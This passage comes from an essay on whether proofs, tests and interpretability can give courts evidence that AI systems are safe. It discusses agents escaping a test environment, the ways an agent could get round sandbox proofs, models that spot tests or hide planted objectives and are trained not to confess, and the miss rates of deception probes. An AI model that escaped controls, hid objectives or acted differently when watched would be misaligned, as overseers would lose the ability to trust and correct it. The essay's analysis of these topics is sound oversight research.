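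Katz, Barrett and colleagues studied that obstacle in *Reluplex* (2017) and proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is *NP-complete*. Solutions to problems in the class NP are quick to check once found, and NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class. Nobody knows a fast method for solving every instance of an NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists think none exists.

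The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. A 3-SAT puzzle lists conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the task is to determine whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems built this way. Each variable becomes an input to the network, and the outputs can reach certain values only if the puzzle has a solution. A tool that could quickly verify every ReLU network could therefore quickly solve every such puzzle.

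The NP-complete question is whether an input exists that violates the property. Given such an input, a court can confirm the violation by running the network on it once. Proving that no such input exists may require an extremely long proof, and most theorists expect that some of these proofs are too long for anyone to write down. A network might therefore be safe without its developer ever having a practical way to prove it.

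Stanovsky and colleagues rely on this kind of result when they argue that proofs can't support AI regulation. They write that even guaranteeing that a language model starts each sentence with a capital letter is NP-complete, and would require a major breakthrough in computer science. This goes too far, because NP-completeness describes how the worst-case difficulty grows across a whole family of networks. A regulator would be dealing with one particular network, which may be much easier to check.

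Their example also has a simple solution. A developer can pass the model's output through a short conventional program that capitalises the first letter of every sentence, and prove that program correct. The hardest part would be defining a sentence, given abbreviations and names like "iPhone". But nobody can write a short program that recognises every reply that would help a poisoner, so this solution doesn't work for the harms that worry legislators. Stanovsky and colleagues are right that nobody can currently verify such properties for a large language model.

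### How large a network can tools verify?

Ladner and colleagues report on a verification competition held in July 2026. The main track had 3,373 problems, each with a network, a property and a time limit. The best tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94 per cent), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a violation in 1,182. Researchers choose competition problems that are neither trivial nor hopeless, so this doesn't mean the tool could verify 94 per cent of networks in general.

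The largest network, an image classifier called VGGNet-16, has 138 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A language model with a trillion parameters would be about 7,000 times larger. Language models also use the transformer architecture, which is harder to verify than a plain ReLU network. One set of problems uses two transformers that classify images. Its designers made them unusually shallow and narrow, with at most 76,000 parameters, and they classify only about 60 per cent of the images correctly.

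The properties are narrow too. A typical one is that a network will give a particular photograph the same label if no pixel's brightness changes by more than 1/255 of the full range. A proof of this doesn't cover any other photograph or show that the label was right. Other properties must hold across the whole range of situations that a machine's controller might face, but the networks involved have no more than about 4,000 parameters and six inputs.

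One set of problems is based on the EU law that requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human. The researchers collected questions such as "Are you a robot?" and generated many rewordings of each. A language model converted every version into a list of 30 numbers. The researchers then drew the smallest box around the numbers for each question and its rewordings, and used the verification tools to try to prove that a small network recognises every point in the box as this kind of question.

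If the tool succeeds, the proof covers infinitely many points, but it doesn't cover rewordings that fall outside the box, the conversion into numbers, or the chatbot's eventual answer. A court that heard only that the disclosure system was "formally verified" might easily believe that the chatbot always tells the truth about being a machine.

Verification tools also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT, a leading tool, that were wrong or lacked the required example of a violation, but only one from α,β-CROWN. Some errors arise because most tools reason about exact numbers while computers round them, so a property may hold in exact arithmetic but fail by a tiny margin on a real machine. The organisers hope eventually to require a checkable proof whenever a tool reports that a property holds. Until then, a court would have to trust the tool. An independent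 check is even more desirable for tools like the runner-up, Vibecheck, which was built mostly by an AI coding agent.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose a more ambitious use of proofs in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their programme combines a specification of which effects on the world are acceptable, a world model that predicts the effects of the AI's actions, and a verifier that certifies that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The certificate may limit the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out, and that limit is the δ that an outcome-guaranteeing standard needs.

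Critics object that nobody knows how to write the specification or build the world model. Proving that an AI system will never design a harmful molecule, for example, would apparently require a definition of harm and a model of the whole human body.

The essay *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* replies that a proof can be useful without a complete model of the world. Nobody has to verify Newton's laws to prove that, if they hold, a car will not crash in a given situation. Nor does safe driving mean that no accident can happen, since a careful driver can still be hit by a reckless one. It means that the driver doesn't cause one. The essay points to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules in mathematical form. One of them gives the minimum distance d between a car and the car in front:

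d = vr + ½ar² + (v + ar)²/2b − u²/2c

Here v is the speed of the rear car and u is the speed of the front car. The rear car takes r seconds to respond and may accelerate at up to a during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most c. If both cars travel at 30 metres per second, r is half a second, and a, b and c are 2, 5 and 8 metres per second squared, the minimum distance is about 55 metres.

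A court could check from a car's logs whether it kept the 55-metre distance, and a car that keeps it is guaranteed not to hit the one in front as long as the assumptions hold. But if worn brakes slow the rear car at only 4 metres per second squared, it would need about 79 metres and could still crash while following the rule, so the guarantee depends on somebody inspecting the brakes.

The essay doesn't require anyone to verify the neural network that drives the car, because a simple program with a proof of correctness could block any command that would break the rules. But that program still depends on detecting what is on the road. The essay would use ordinary engineering methods to estimate how often sensors fail, but self-driving cars recognise pedestrians with neural networks, whose mistakes are much harder to predict than a camera failure. A limit on those mistakes would have to come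 largely from testing.

For biological weapons, the essay suggests borrowing a rule from human law, such as a ban on materially assisting an attack, and blocking every request that might break it. This avoids the need to model the human body, but the essay concedes that such a rule is difficult to formalise, and that for the risks of AI systems acting on their own, people would have to define safety before proofs could mean anything.

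I think the reply succeeds for driving and largely fails for general-purpose models. Road safety depends heavily on positions and speeds, which are easy to measure, and traffic law had settled most of the rules long before anyone tried to write them as equations. Whether a model's answer gives "material assistance" depends on what the answer means and what the reader will do with it. A developer could prove that a filter blocks every answer a classifier marks as dangerous. But the classifier would be another neural network, and the proof wouldn't show that it marks the right answers.

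The clearest progress since 2024 has been in writing proofs, which was never the most disputed part of the programme.

### Cheap proofs about ordinary software

Verifying conventional software used to take a great deal of expert labour, such as the roughly 20 person-years spent on seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude has now proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal-methods company.

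All of the libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds programs huge numbers of semi-random inputs to see whether they crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude's proofs instead cover every possible input under 64 megabytes, for 239 starting points for these tests. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. The proofs show that the program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

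OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines. A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed roughly 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the random tests had missed and prepared fixes for them.

The specification was easy to obtain because the existing tests already contained it. Nearly everybody agrees that a program should not crash, whatever it is for. The model of the surroundings was also manageable, since it covered RISC-V processors and the relevant parts of Linux. Most servers use other processors, but a week later *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) announced a similar proof for a program on x86, a much more common and more complicated type of processor.

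A program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. To rule those out, engineers need a specification of the right answers, which they sometimes have. According to OpenNET, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a method of compressing data, conforms to RFC 1950, a public technical standard. Such a proof is especially convincing because independent engineers wrote the standard long before anyone tried to prove that the code met it.

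Where no such document exists, people have to write the specification. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that because proofs have become easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and the choice of assumptions. The software company Succinct reports in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that when it used Claude to formalise a cryptography paper, the definitions and theorem statements took more human work than the proofs, because auditors had to read every line and compare it with the paper.

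The phrase "formally verified" can also give buyers too much confidence. Symbolic Software (2026) criticised the maker of a verified cryptographic library that had produced wrong outputs because of a bug in one of its internal components. It called the maker's explanation "technically accurate and practically misleading", because users cared whether the library worked, not which layer had failed. A court would need the information that Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, recommends developers provide: what they verified, against which specifications and on which assumptions.

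### Proofs about the software around a model

AI developers surround their models with conventional software that restricts which files and networks an agent can reach, records what the agent does, and holds risky actions until a person approves them. Developers can now realistically hope to prove important properties of this software, such as that it has no memory errors an agent could exploit to escape.

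Suppose a test environment should let an agent contact only one server, which supplies the files it needs. The developer places a small program between the agent and the network, and proves that the program never opens a connection to any other address, whatever the agent sends. The proof therefore holds for every possible model, including one that suspects a test or has a hidden objective. The same-record argument doesn't affect this guarantee, because nobody needs to tell a safe model from an unsafe one.

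Such a guarantee would have been relevant to the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment. But it would cover only the escape routes included in the developer's mathematical model. An agent might still attack the permitted server and use it to reach others, exploit a hardware fault that the model leaves out, or persuade an employee to change the settings.

The guarantee also becomes less useful as people give agents more freedom. An assistant that can send emails, browse the web and spend money can do a lot of harm without breaking any technical restriction. A developer could prove that the assistant never sends an email without a person's approval, but not that its emails are honest.

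Even unlimited computing power would not extend these proofs to a model's choices, because harm often depends on facts that the model doesn't have. Suppose a chemistry student and a terrorist type the same question about how to keep a compound stable. The model receives identical input, so it can't systematically treat them differently. Refusing deprives the student of a useful answer, and answering may help the terrorist. A specification that covers only questions and answers can't get both cases right. It would have to include who is asking and what they will do next, which again requires a model of the world.

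### What a court would decide

Legislators could require developers to prove that their systems meet a formal specification. Kekatos and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act already create demand for evidence that auditors can check, although neither law requires proofs. A court could run a program to check the proof at little expense, and would rarely have to decide between experts who disagree about whether it is valid.

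The court would still have to decide whether the proof applied to the system in use, which should be manageable. A digital fingerprint can show that the developer released the same program it proved correct, and the developer would have to supply a new proof after an update. After an accident, the parties could use logs and physical evidence to argue about whether the proof's assumptions had held.

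Disputes about the specification would be harder. A developer that could choose its own specification might prove something that has little to do with safety, such as that its chatbot never writes more than 10,000 words, and truthfully advertise the product as formally verified. The legislature or a regulator would therefore have to write or approve the specification. Companies, campaigners and experts would then argue about its definitions, much as they now do about technical standards, and a firm that disliked the result might ask a court to decide whether the regulator had interpreted the statute correctly.

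Independent review can help because outsiders can compare the formal definitions with a company's claims. In October 2025, Succinct announced that it had partnered with the security firm Nethermind to verify the core parts of a system that proves programs have run correctly. Gunton later reviewed the work and concluded that it had established strong security properties for some parts, but also described gaps that reviewers had only recently discovered. The verified parts imitate a processor whose instructions engineers had already defined in detail. A regulator trying to define "material assistance with a biological weapon" would have no comparably detailed definition to start from.

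## Can inspecting a model's internals supply what tests cannot?

Tests cover only a sample of what a model might do, and a proof of safety needs a definition of harm that nobody can yet write for a general-purpose model. Another source of evidence is the model's own computation, which *interpretability* researchers study to learn what the model represents and why it acts as it does. Their methods would be most useful to courts when a developer claims that a model lacks something, such as a hidden objective, because tests are weak evidence for such claims.

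### Presence and absence

A single working cyberattack proves that a model can write one, even if its later attempts fail. Tests cannot prove in the same way that a model has no hidden objective, because that claim covers every situation the model could meet, including ones that no tester thought of. The rule of three gives an upper bound on how often a model misbehaves in situations like the tested ones, but a hidden objective might affect behaviour only when the model gets a rare opportunity, such as access to the server that stores its weights.

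The value of a search that finds nothing depends on its miss rate, m, the probability that it fails to find a hidden objective when one exists. Suppose a judge initially puts the probability of a hidden objective at 50 per cent, and the search never reports one that doesn't exist. After the search finds nothing, the probability that the objective exists is m/(1 + m). A search that misses 5 per cent of hidden objectives lowers the probability to about 5 per cent, but one that misses 80 per cent lowers it only to 44 per cent. With behavioural tests alone, nobody knows m for a model that may recognise a test and behave well until it is over.

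Inspection could lower m, and it also changes the same-record argument. When two models run on the same software, their weights and input determine the probability of every reply, so a safe model and an unsafe one must have different weights. A court with the weights in evidence would have a record that distinguishes the two. But someone would still have to find the difference among billions of numbers, using tools that extract only a little of the information in them.

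### Tools for looking inside

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. Most interpretability tools read or change these numbers.

A *linear probe* is a simple detector for one property, such as deception. Researchers collect the model's activations a₁, a₂, … from answers they labelled honest or deceptive. A program then finds weights w₁, w₂, … and a constant b so that the score w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b tends to be higher for the deceptive answers. A score above a chosen threshold triggers an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more deception but causes more false alarms. A probe can also respond to something that merely accompanies deception in the labelled examples, such as talk of secrets.

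*Sparse autoencoders* don't need labelled examples. Models represent more concepts than they have activations, so each activation helps represent many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder converts the activations into a much longer list of "features", nearly all of them zero at any moment, from which it can roughly reconstruct the activations. Ideally each feature matches one concept, but a person or another AI model has to work out which, and may get it wrong.

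*Activation patching* tests whether particular activations in a model affect its behaviour. Researchers might run a model on a dangerous request that it refuses and a harmless one that it answers, then copy some activations from the harmless run into the dangerous one. If the model stops refusing, the activations they replaced helped cause the refusal. A probe alone can show that a model contains information, but not that the model uses it.

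### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu argue that AI laws already rely on claims of absence that outsiders cannot check. They distinguish whether a developer's evidence satisfies the wording of the law (legal sufficiency) from whether an independent party could confirm the underlying claim (feasibility of verification). For example, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to "correctly interpret" its output, but sets no measure of correctness. A provider could arguably comply by giving overseers a map of the words that supposedly influenced the output most, even if the map did not accurately reflect how the model reached it.

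To see how common this is, Seth and Sankarapu coded 17 laws, codes and strategies from 13 jurisdictions, plus four comparison cases. For each, they judged how much access to a model the accepted evidence assumes, from behaviour alone to full inspection of the weights. They compared this with the access that outside evaluators such as AISI and METR routinely got under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. An entry is green if that access is enough, amber if special arrangements could close the gap, and red if widely used tools could not close it. Their table has three red entries, including SB 53, and sixteen amber ones. Only Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit, is partly green, because it mostly concerns measurable properties such as robustness and bias.

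Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that their coding depends heavily on judgement, and they checked only four of the 21 entries against the primary text. Some results are hard to reconcile. Their table gives SB 53 and Article 55 of the EU Act the same level of access, but one is red and the other amber. The United Arab Emirates' strategy is amber although the table gives no access level for it. Seth and Sankarapu also wrongly state that SB 53 has no civil penalties.

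Seth and Sankarapu's main finding, that no instrument is fully green, holds when they recode the disputed entries. But it follows almost directly from their assumption that each instrument makes some claim about hidden properties, which is doubtful for SB 53. A court could check each duty in that law without knowing whether the model has a hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu accept that a developer can comply while the gap remains, and that legislators may have deliberately chosen to regulate the process. For SB 53, then, the gap is mainly between what a court can verify and what the public would like to conclude. Their criticism applies better to the EU Act, which requires developers of the largest models to mitigate systemic risks and therefore to form a view of how dangerous a model is.

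Seth and Sankarapu also have an interest in the subject, since a legal requirement for interpretability evidence could benefit their employer, Lexsi Labs. The lab describes its research as combining interpretability, alignment and governance. The technology company Aurionpro sells banks an AI platform that draws on the lab's research and governance capabilities (Gothi, 2025, *Aurionpro launches AurionAI for production-ready banking AI*). Their proposal is fairly modest, though. Seth and Sankarapu want a voluntary pilot rather than a mandate, and they list results that would change their minds, such as behavioural tests routinely catching hidden objectives before release.

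### Finding a planted objective

Researchers can estimate how often inspection misses a flaw by planting one in a model and asking others to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, a form of *reward hacking* (earning high scores in training without doing what the trainers wanted). Four teams that didn't know the objective looked for it, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

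Seth and Sankarapu cite this game in favour of interpretability, because the teams with interpretability tools did much better than the team denied access to data. But that comparison does not separate the effect of the tools from the effect of the data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that interpretability tools worked in earlier experiments by helping the auditor trace odd behaviour to the training data that caused it, so an expert given only a model's weights might have done much worse.

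Anthropic therefore ran a version of the game without the training data. The target was a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 with one hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. An AI auditor had to name the motivation. Its new tool, a *natural language autoencoder*, works in three steps:

1. One copy of the model converts a set of activations into a description in ordinary English.
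2. A second copy tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone.
3. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activations closely match the originals, which encourages more informative descriptions.

With this tool, the auditor identified the motivation in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, compared with under 3 per cent without it, even when the auditor had other interpretability tools. This is a large improvement, but the auditor still missed the motivation at least 85 per cent of the time, so its failure to find one is weak evidence that none exists.

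In a much larger comparison, Sheshadri and colleagues produced 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated every version 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each attempt. With ordinary chat alone, it named the behaviour 35.5 per cent of the time.

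The most successful tool used another AI model to write many varied snippets of text for the target to continue. It raised the success rate to 58.0 per cent without inspecting the target's internals. Tools that read or altered activations raised the average from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with the strongest training against confession.

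Some of these failures were the auditor's fault. For one model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. A more capable auditor might use the same evidence better. The results are also hard to apply to a real audit, because every model in the experiment had something to find and the auditor had to make ten guesses whatever the evidence showed. The success rates therefore don't show how often the auditor would report a problem in a model that has none.

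### Error rates of probes and autoencoders

Seth and Sankarapu cite a 2025 study by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in which probes detected 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest ones.

*AgentDecept* (2026), which tested probes on AI agents working under pressure, had less success. Its probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But at a threshold that wrongly flagged 2 per cent of neutral turns, the probe caught only 56.8 per cent of the tasks that contained falsification, and at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent, it caught 18.9 per cent.

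Even these figures may overstate how well the probe works, because false alarms are counted per turn and detections per task. If a task has 20 innocent turns and the errors are independent, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per turn gives an 18 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, almost the same as the share of real falsification the probe caught. Errors within one task are probably related, which would make the true chance lower.

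The agents in *AgentDecept* ran on Google's Gemini, while the probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed records of what the agents had done. An outside expert could therefore use the probe without access to Gemini's weights. But GLM's activations depend only on the record, so the probe can't distinguish between two agents that leave identical records.

Sparse autoencoders have mostly disappointed as detectors. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared them with simpler probes, and Seth and Sankarapu summarise this and related work as finding that they do worse than probes at practical tasks, and in one case worse than random baselines. Sheshadri and colleagues found that they gave little benefit on any group of models, though they did help with one model that was biased against AI regulation. Ordinary questioning exposed the bias in only 1 of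 16 attempts. After the autoencoder picked out features about AI governance and criticism of government, the auditor asked about AI policy and succeeded in 8 of 16. An investigator can confirm a lead like this by questioning the model, so it doesn't matter much if the tool is unreliable. But if the tool finds nothing, the investigator can't confirm in the same way that there is nothing to find.

The table applies the earlier formula to these results, assuming that the judge starts with a probability of 50 per cent and that there are no false alarms. The last column therefore shows the lowest probability that would remain.

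| Search | Share found | Probability of presence after an empty search |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's probes, for a deceptive response | 95–99% | 1–5% |
| *AgentDecept* probe, 2% false alarms per turn | 56.8% | 30% |
| *AgentDecept* probe, 1% false alarms per turn | 18.9% | 45% |
| Anthropic's auditor with a natural language autoencoder | 12–15% | 46–47% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues: best tool, easiest models | 86.6% | 12% |
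| Sheshadri and colleagues: average tool, hardest models | 22.2% | 44% |

Repeating a search helps if the search misses flaws by chance. An auditor with an independent 15 per cent chance of finding a flaw on each attempt would find it at least once in 16 attempts about 93 per cent of the time. But a tool may miss the same flaw every time. In one of Sheshadri and colleagues' examples, models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else, and none of the tools that examined activations helped find this behaviour.

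### Safety claims in developers' reports

Developers already use inspection when deciding whether to release a model. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. In a test of whether a model would take destructive actions while coding, the tool's descriptions of the model's internals showed signs that it suspected a test 16 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent in real conversations. The model never wrote down this suspicion, so transcripts could not have supplied this evidence, which affects how far anyone should trust the test.

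The descriptions can be wrong, however. In one example from Anthropic, the tool reported the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" when the text contained nothing like it. Claims about the model's reasoning are harder for a reader to check than claims about the text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the training does not explicitly reward faithful explanations. They corroborated their findings by other means, such as changing the prompt and using other interpretability tools.

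Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is "very unlikely" in the company's models. The term broadly means a serious flaw that affects a model's behaviour in most situations and that nobody has noticed. The report bases this conclusion on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misaligned models, a review of how Anthropic trained the models in question, and an assessment of the finished models. Each of these alone justifies only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

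Combining different kinds of evidence makes sense if they can fail separately. But if Anthropic's methods always miss some kind of misalignment, the assessment of the new models would be wrong and the reassuring experience with earlier ones would be misleading. The report lists as limitations that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that their abilities or inclinations might change suddenly as they grow.

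A claim like this could bring the question of hidden objectives into court, even though SB 53 doesn't require developers to prove that a model has none. The law bans false statements, so a judge might have to examine the grounds for "very unlikely". But the good-faith exemption would probably protect a developer that had searched carefully and disclosed the limits of its methods.

Inspection still has a supporting role in these reports. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 places its analysis of the models' internals in a chapter on the reliability of its alignment assessment. The company raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. For Mythos 5.2, as cheema describes, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript,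 and a judge scored it from 1 to 10 on whether awareness of a test had shaped the model's choices. The reported percentages are the share of transcripts that scored 6 or higher, so they depend on the judge's opinion as well as on the activations.

The research most likely to support a strong claim that a model has no hidden objective has also lost priority. In principle, researchers could show this by breaking the whole network into understandable parts and accounting for each one. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved away from such ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems it could solve directly. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, towards monitoring models and finding the causes of misbehaviour. One reason is urgency, because models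 do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

Inspecting a model's internals is also a promising way for courts to investigate the cause of an incident. Lindsey writes that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, an expert could examine whether the agents represented their targets as real. This is much easier than determining whether a model has any dangerous objective at all, because the expert is looking for something specific at a known moment.

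### Evidence that a court could use

Courts apply their own rules to expert evidence, but any judge would want to know how often a method is wrong, which an AUROC score doesn't show. Seth and Sankarapu's proposed pilot would require a probe to score at least 0.95, alongside evidence from patching and from comparing the model before and after safety training. The probe in *AgentDecept* would meet that minimum with a score of 0.979, yet it missed 81 per cent of falsification at its stricter threshold. It would be better to fix the threshold in advance and state both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, measured on whole tasks and on models that behave honestly as well as those that don't.

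An opposing expert should also be able to repeat the result. A probe's result is easy to repeat because a probe is only a list of weights and a threshold, and anyone who applies it to the same activations will get essentially the same score. The experts could still dispute the other side's choice of training examples. Audits by AI agents are less repeatable. The auditor with the sparse autoencoder found the bias against regulation in 8 of 16 attempts. At that rate, two experts who each ran the audit once would reach different conclusions about half the time. A court would need many runs, and a rule for combining them that both sides had accepted before seeing the results.

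Repeating an inspection requires access to the model, and often to its training data. Developers guard model weights because a thief could run the model without its safeguards. Courts have dealt with a similar problem in software disputes by letting experts examine secret source code under a confidentiality order. For AI, Seth and Sankarapu suggest a secure enclave, protected hardware in which an expert can run agreed tests on a model without being able to copy it. They think this is feasible for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not yet for full activation patching on models above about 405 billion. For those larger models, the expert might have to work on the developer's machines and use a digital fingerprint to confirm that the model is the one in dispute.

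The hardest requirement is to show that a method works on models not built for an experiment. Researchers call a model with a deliberately planted flaw a *model organism*, and how it is built strongly affects how easy the flaw is to find. Averaged across tools, Sheshadri and colleagues' auditor succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had weaker training against confessing it, but only 22.2 per cent of the time on models that had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found a correlation of 0.79 between how readily a model described its planted bias and how well an auditor did without access to the internals. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training of this kind may leave clearer traces than a flaw that develops by accident, and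 that nobody knows which models best resemble future frontier systems.

Flaws that arise naturally test these tools more fairly than planted ones. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages for no obvious reason. Natural language autoencoders helped Anthropic's researchers find the training data responsible, and the researchers could check the explanation against that data. If developers published many such cases, including those where a tool pointed to the wrong cause, an expert could estimate the tools' error rates on ordinary models. The estimate would still understate how often the tools miss flaws, because a flaw that every method overlooks would never be among the published cases.

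## Has passing a legal check meant being safe in the past?

Most AI safety laws are too new for anyone to know how much harm compliant systems will cause. Regulators have had decades to see how compliant cars, aircraft and medical implants perform, and New York City has required audits of AI hiring tools since 2023. Several products that passed their legal checks turned out to be dangerous, but flying and driving have become far safer under rules that rely on such checks.

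### Volkswagen's test mode

Every car sold in the United States needs a certificate from the EPA, the federal environmental regulator, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. In the main test, the car runs on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed pattern of speeds. Regulators wanted cleaner air, particularly less nitrogen oxide (NOx), which is dangerous to health.

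*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports tests of three diesel cars driven around California with portable instruments on board. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of NOx and another 5 to 20 times, although both passed on the laboratory cycle. The third mostly stayed within the limit, except in the hills. *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015) confirms that both high emitters were Volkswagens. The second car averaged 0.016 grams of NOx per kilometre in the laboratory and 0.26 grams, about 16 times as much, on a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State.

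Volkswagen programmed its cars to recognise the official emissions test. The EPA's notice of violation, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, lists the clues the software used, including the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States and agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. A second laboratory could easily have verified the result by repeating the test, but passing it was almost worthless as evidence about pollution on the road.

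American and European rules also ban *defeat devices*, roughly features that weaken a car's emissions controls in normal driving. This ban comes closer to what the public wanted, but courts have found it much harder to apply. About 1.6 million owners have sued a range of car makers in England, alleging that their diesel cars contained such devices. Cockerill (2026) decided the first set of legal issues in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others*, after hearings that ran from October 2025 to March 2026. The experts' reports alone came to over 10,000 pages. The parties agreed that the emissions limits did not apply outside the official test, so the case depended on the meaning of "defeat device".

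Cockerill held that a device counts as a defeat device only if somebody intended it to make the emissions controls work differently when it senses a test. She rejected most of the allegations but found against Mercedes and Peugeot-Citroën on certain features. The European Union's top court had taken a broader view in 2022. In a case about Volkswagen software that reduced one of the emissions controls outside 15 to 33 degrees Celsius, it ruled that a device that keeps a car within the emissions limits only in such a temperature range is in principle a defeat device (Insurance Journal, 2022). The same software could therefore be lawful in London but unlawful in Paris. According to the High Court's official summary of the judgment, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), there was also no entirely satisfactory way to isolate a particular setting's effect on NOx.

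Deliberate cheating explains only part of the gap between emissions in the laboratory and on the road. Cockerill describes a 2016 British government study that found no Volkswagen-style software for recognising the test in other makers' cars, although many of them greatly exceeded the limits on the road. Their makers had designed them to pass a test that covered a small part of normal driving. European regulators later added a test on public roads, which lasts 90 to 120 minutes and is split about equally between urban, rural and motorway driving.

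AI regulators can copy the road test more easily than the ban. On Cockerill's reading, the ban depends on intention, and a similar ban for AI would miss a language model that learned during training to recognise tests without anyone intending it to.

### The passenger's side

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, rates cars for crash protection. In 2012 it introduced a test in which the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier at 40 miles an hour. No law requires a good rating, but car makers advertise their results and design for the test.

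Some carmakers reinforced only the side that IIHS tested. Mueller and Nolan (2016), in *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*, crashed seven small SUVs with "good" driver-side ratings into a barrier on the passenger's side. Only the Hyundai Tucson did well enough for a "good" passenger-side rating, and the others ranged from "acceptable" to "poor" (IIHS, *Small overlap gap*, 2016). Seven vehicles is a small sample, but weak passenger-side protection could matter a good deal, because more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in the United States in 2014.

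The researchers also repeated, on the passenger's side, an older test in which more of the car's front hits the barrier. Both vehicles they tried did well. Mueller told Just Auto that many models are designed for a global market, and that countries where people drive on the left run the older test on the opposite side. Carmakers therefore had a reason to strengthen both sides. Only IIHS ran the newer test, so carmakers had no similar reason to prepare for it on the passenger's side.

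This complicates Stanovsky and colleagues' argument that crash tests work because regulators have a causal theory. Newton's laws let an engineer use the results of a fast crash to predict those of a slower one. They don't let the engineer predict the results of a crash on the right side of a car from one on the left, because those depend on where the maker put the steel. A theory justifies extending a test result only to the conditions it covers, and makers were free to economise on the others. An AI developer might similarly train a model to refuse dangerous requests in the languages a regulator tests, but leave it more compliant in others.

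IIHS fixed the problem by rating the passenger's side as well. When it tested midsize cars in 2017, none had a "poor" or "marginal" structure on that side, according to The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017). Midsize cars differ from the small SUVs, so this is not a clean before-and-after comparison.

### Certified implants with the wrong silicone

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants to several hundred thousand women. European law required it to have a certificate from an approved private body, and it chose and paid the German firm TÜV Rheinland. TÜV assessed PIP's design documents and quality-control system. The documents described medical-grade silicone, but PIP filled many of the implants with a cheaper, unauthorised gel.

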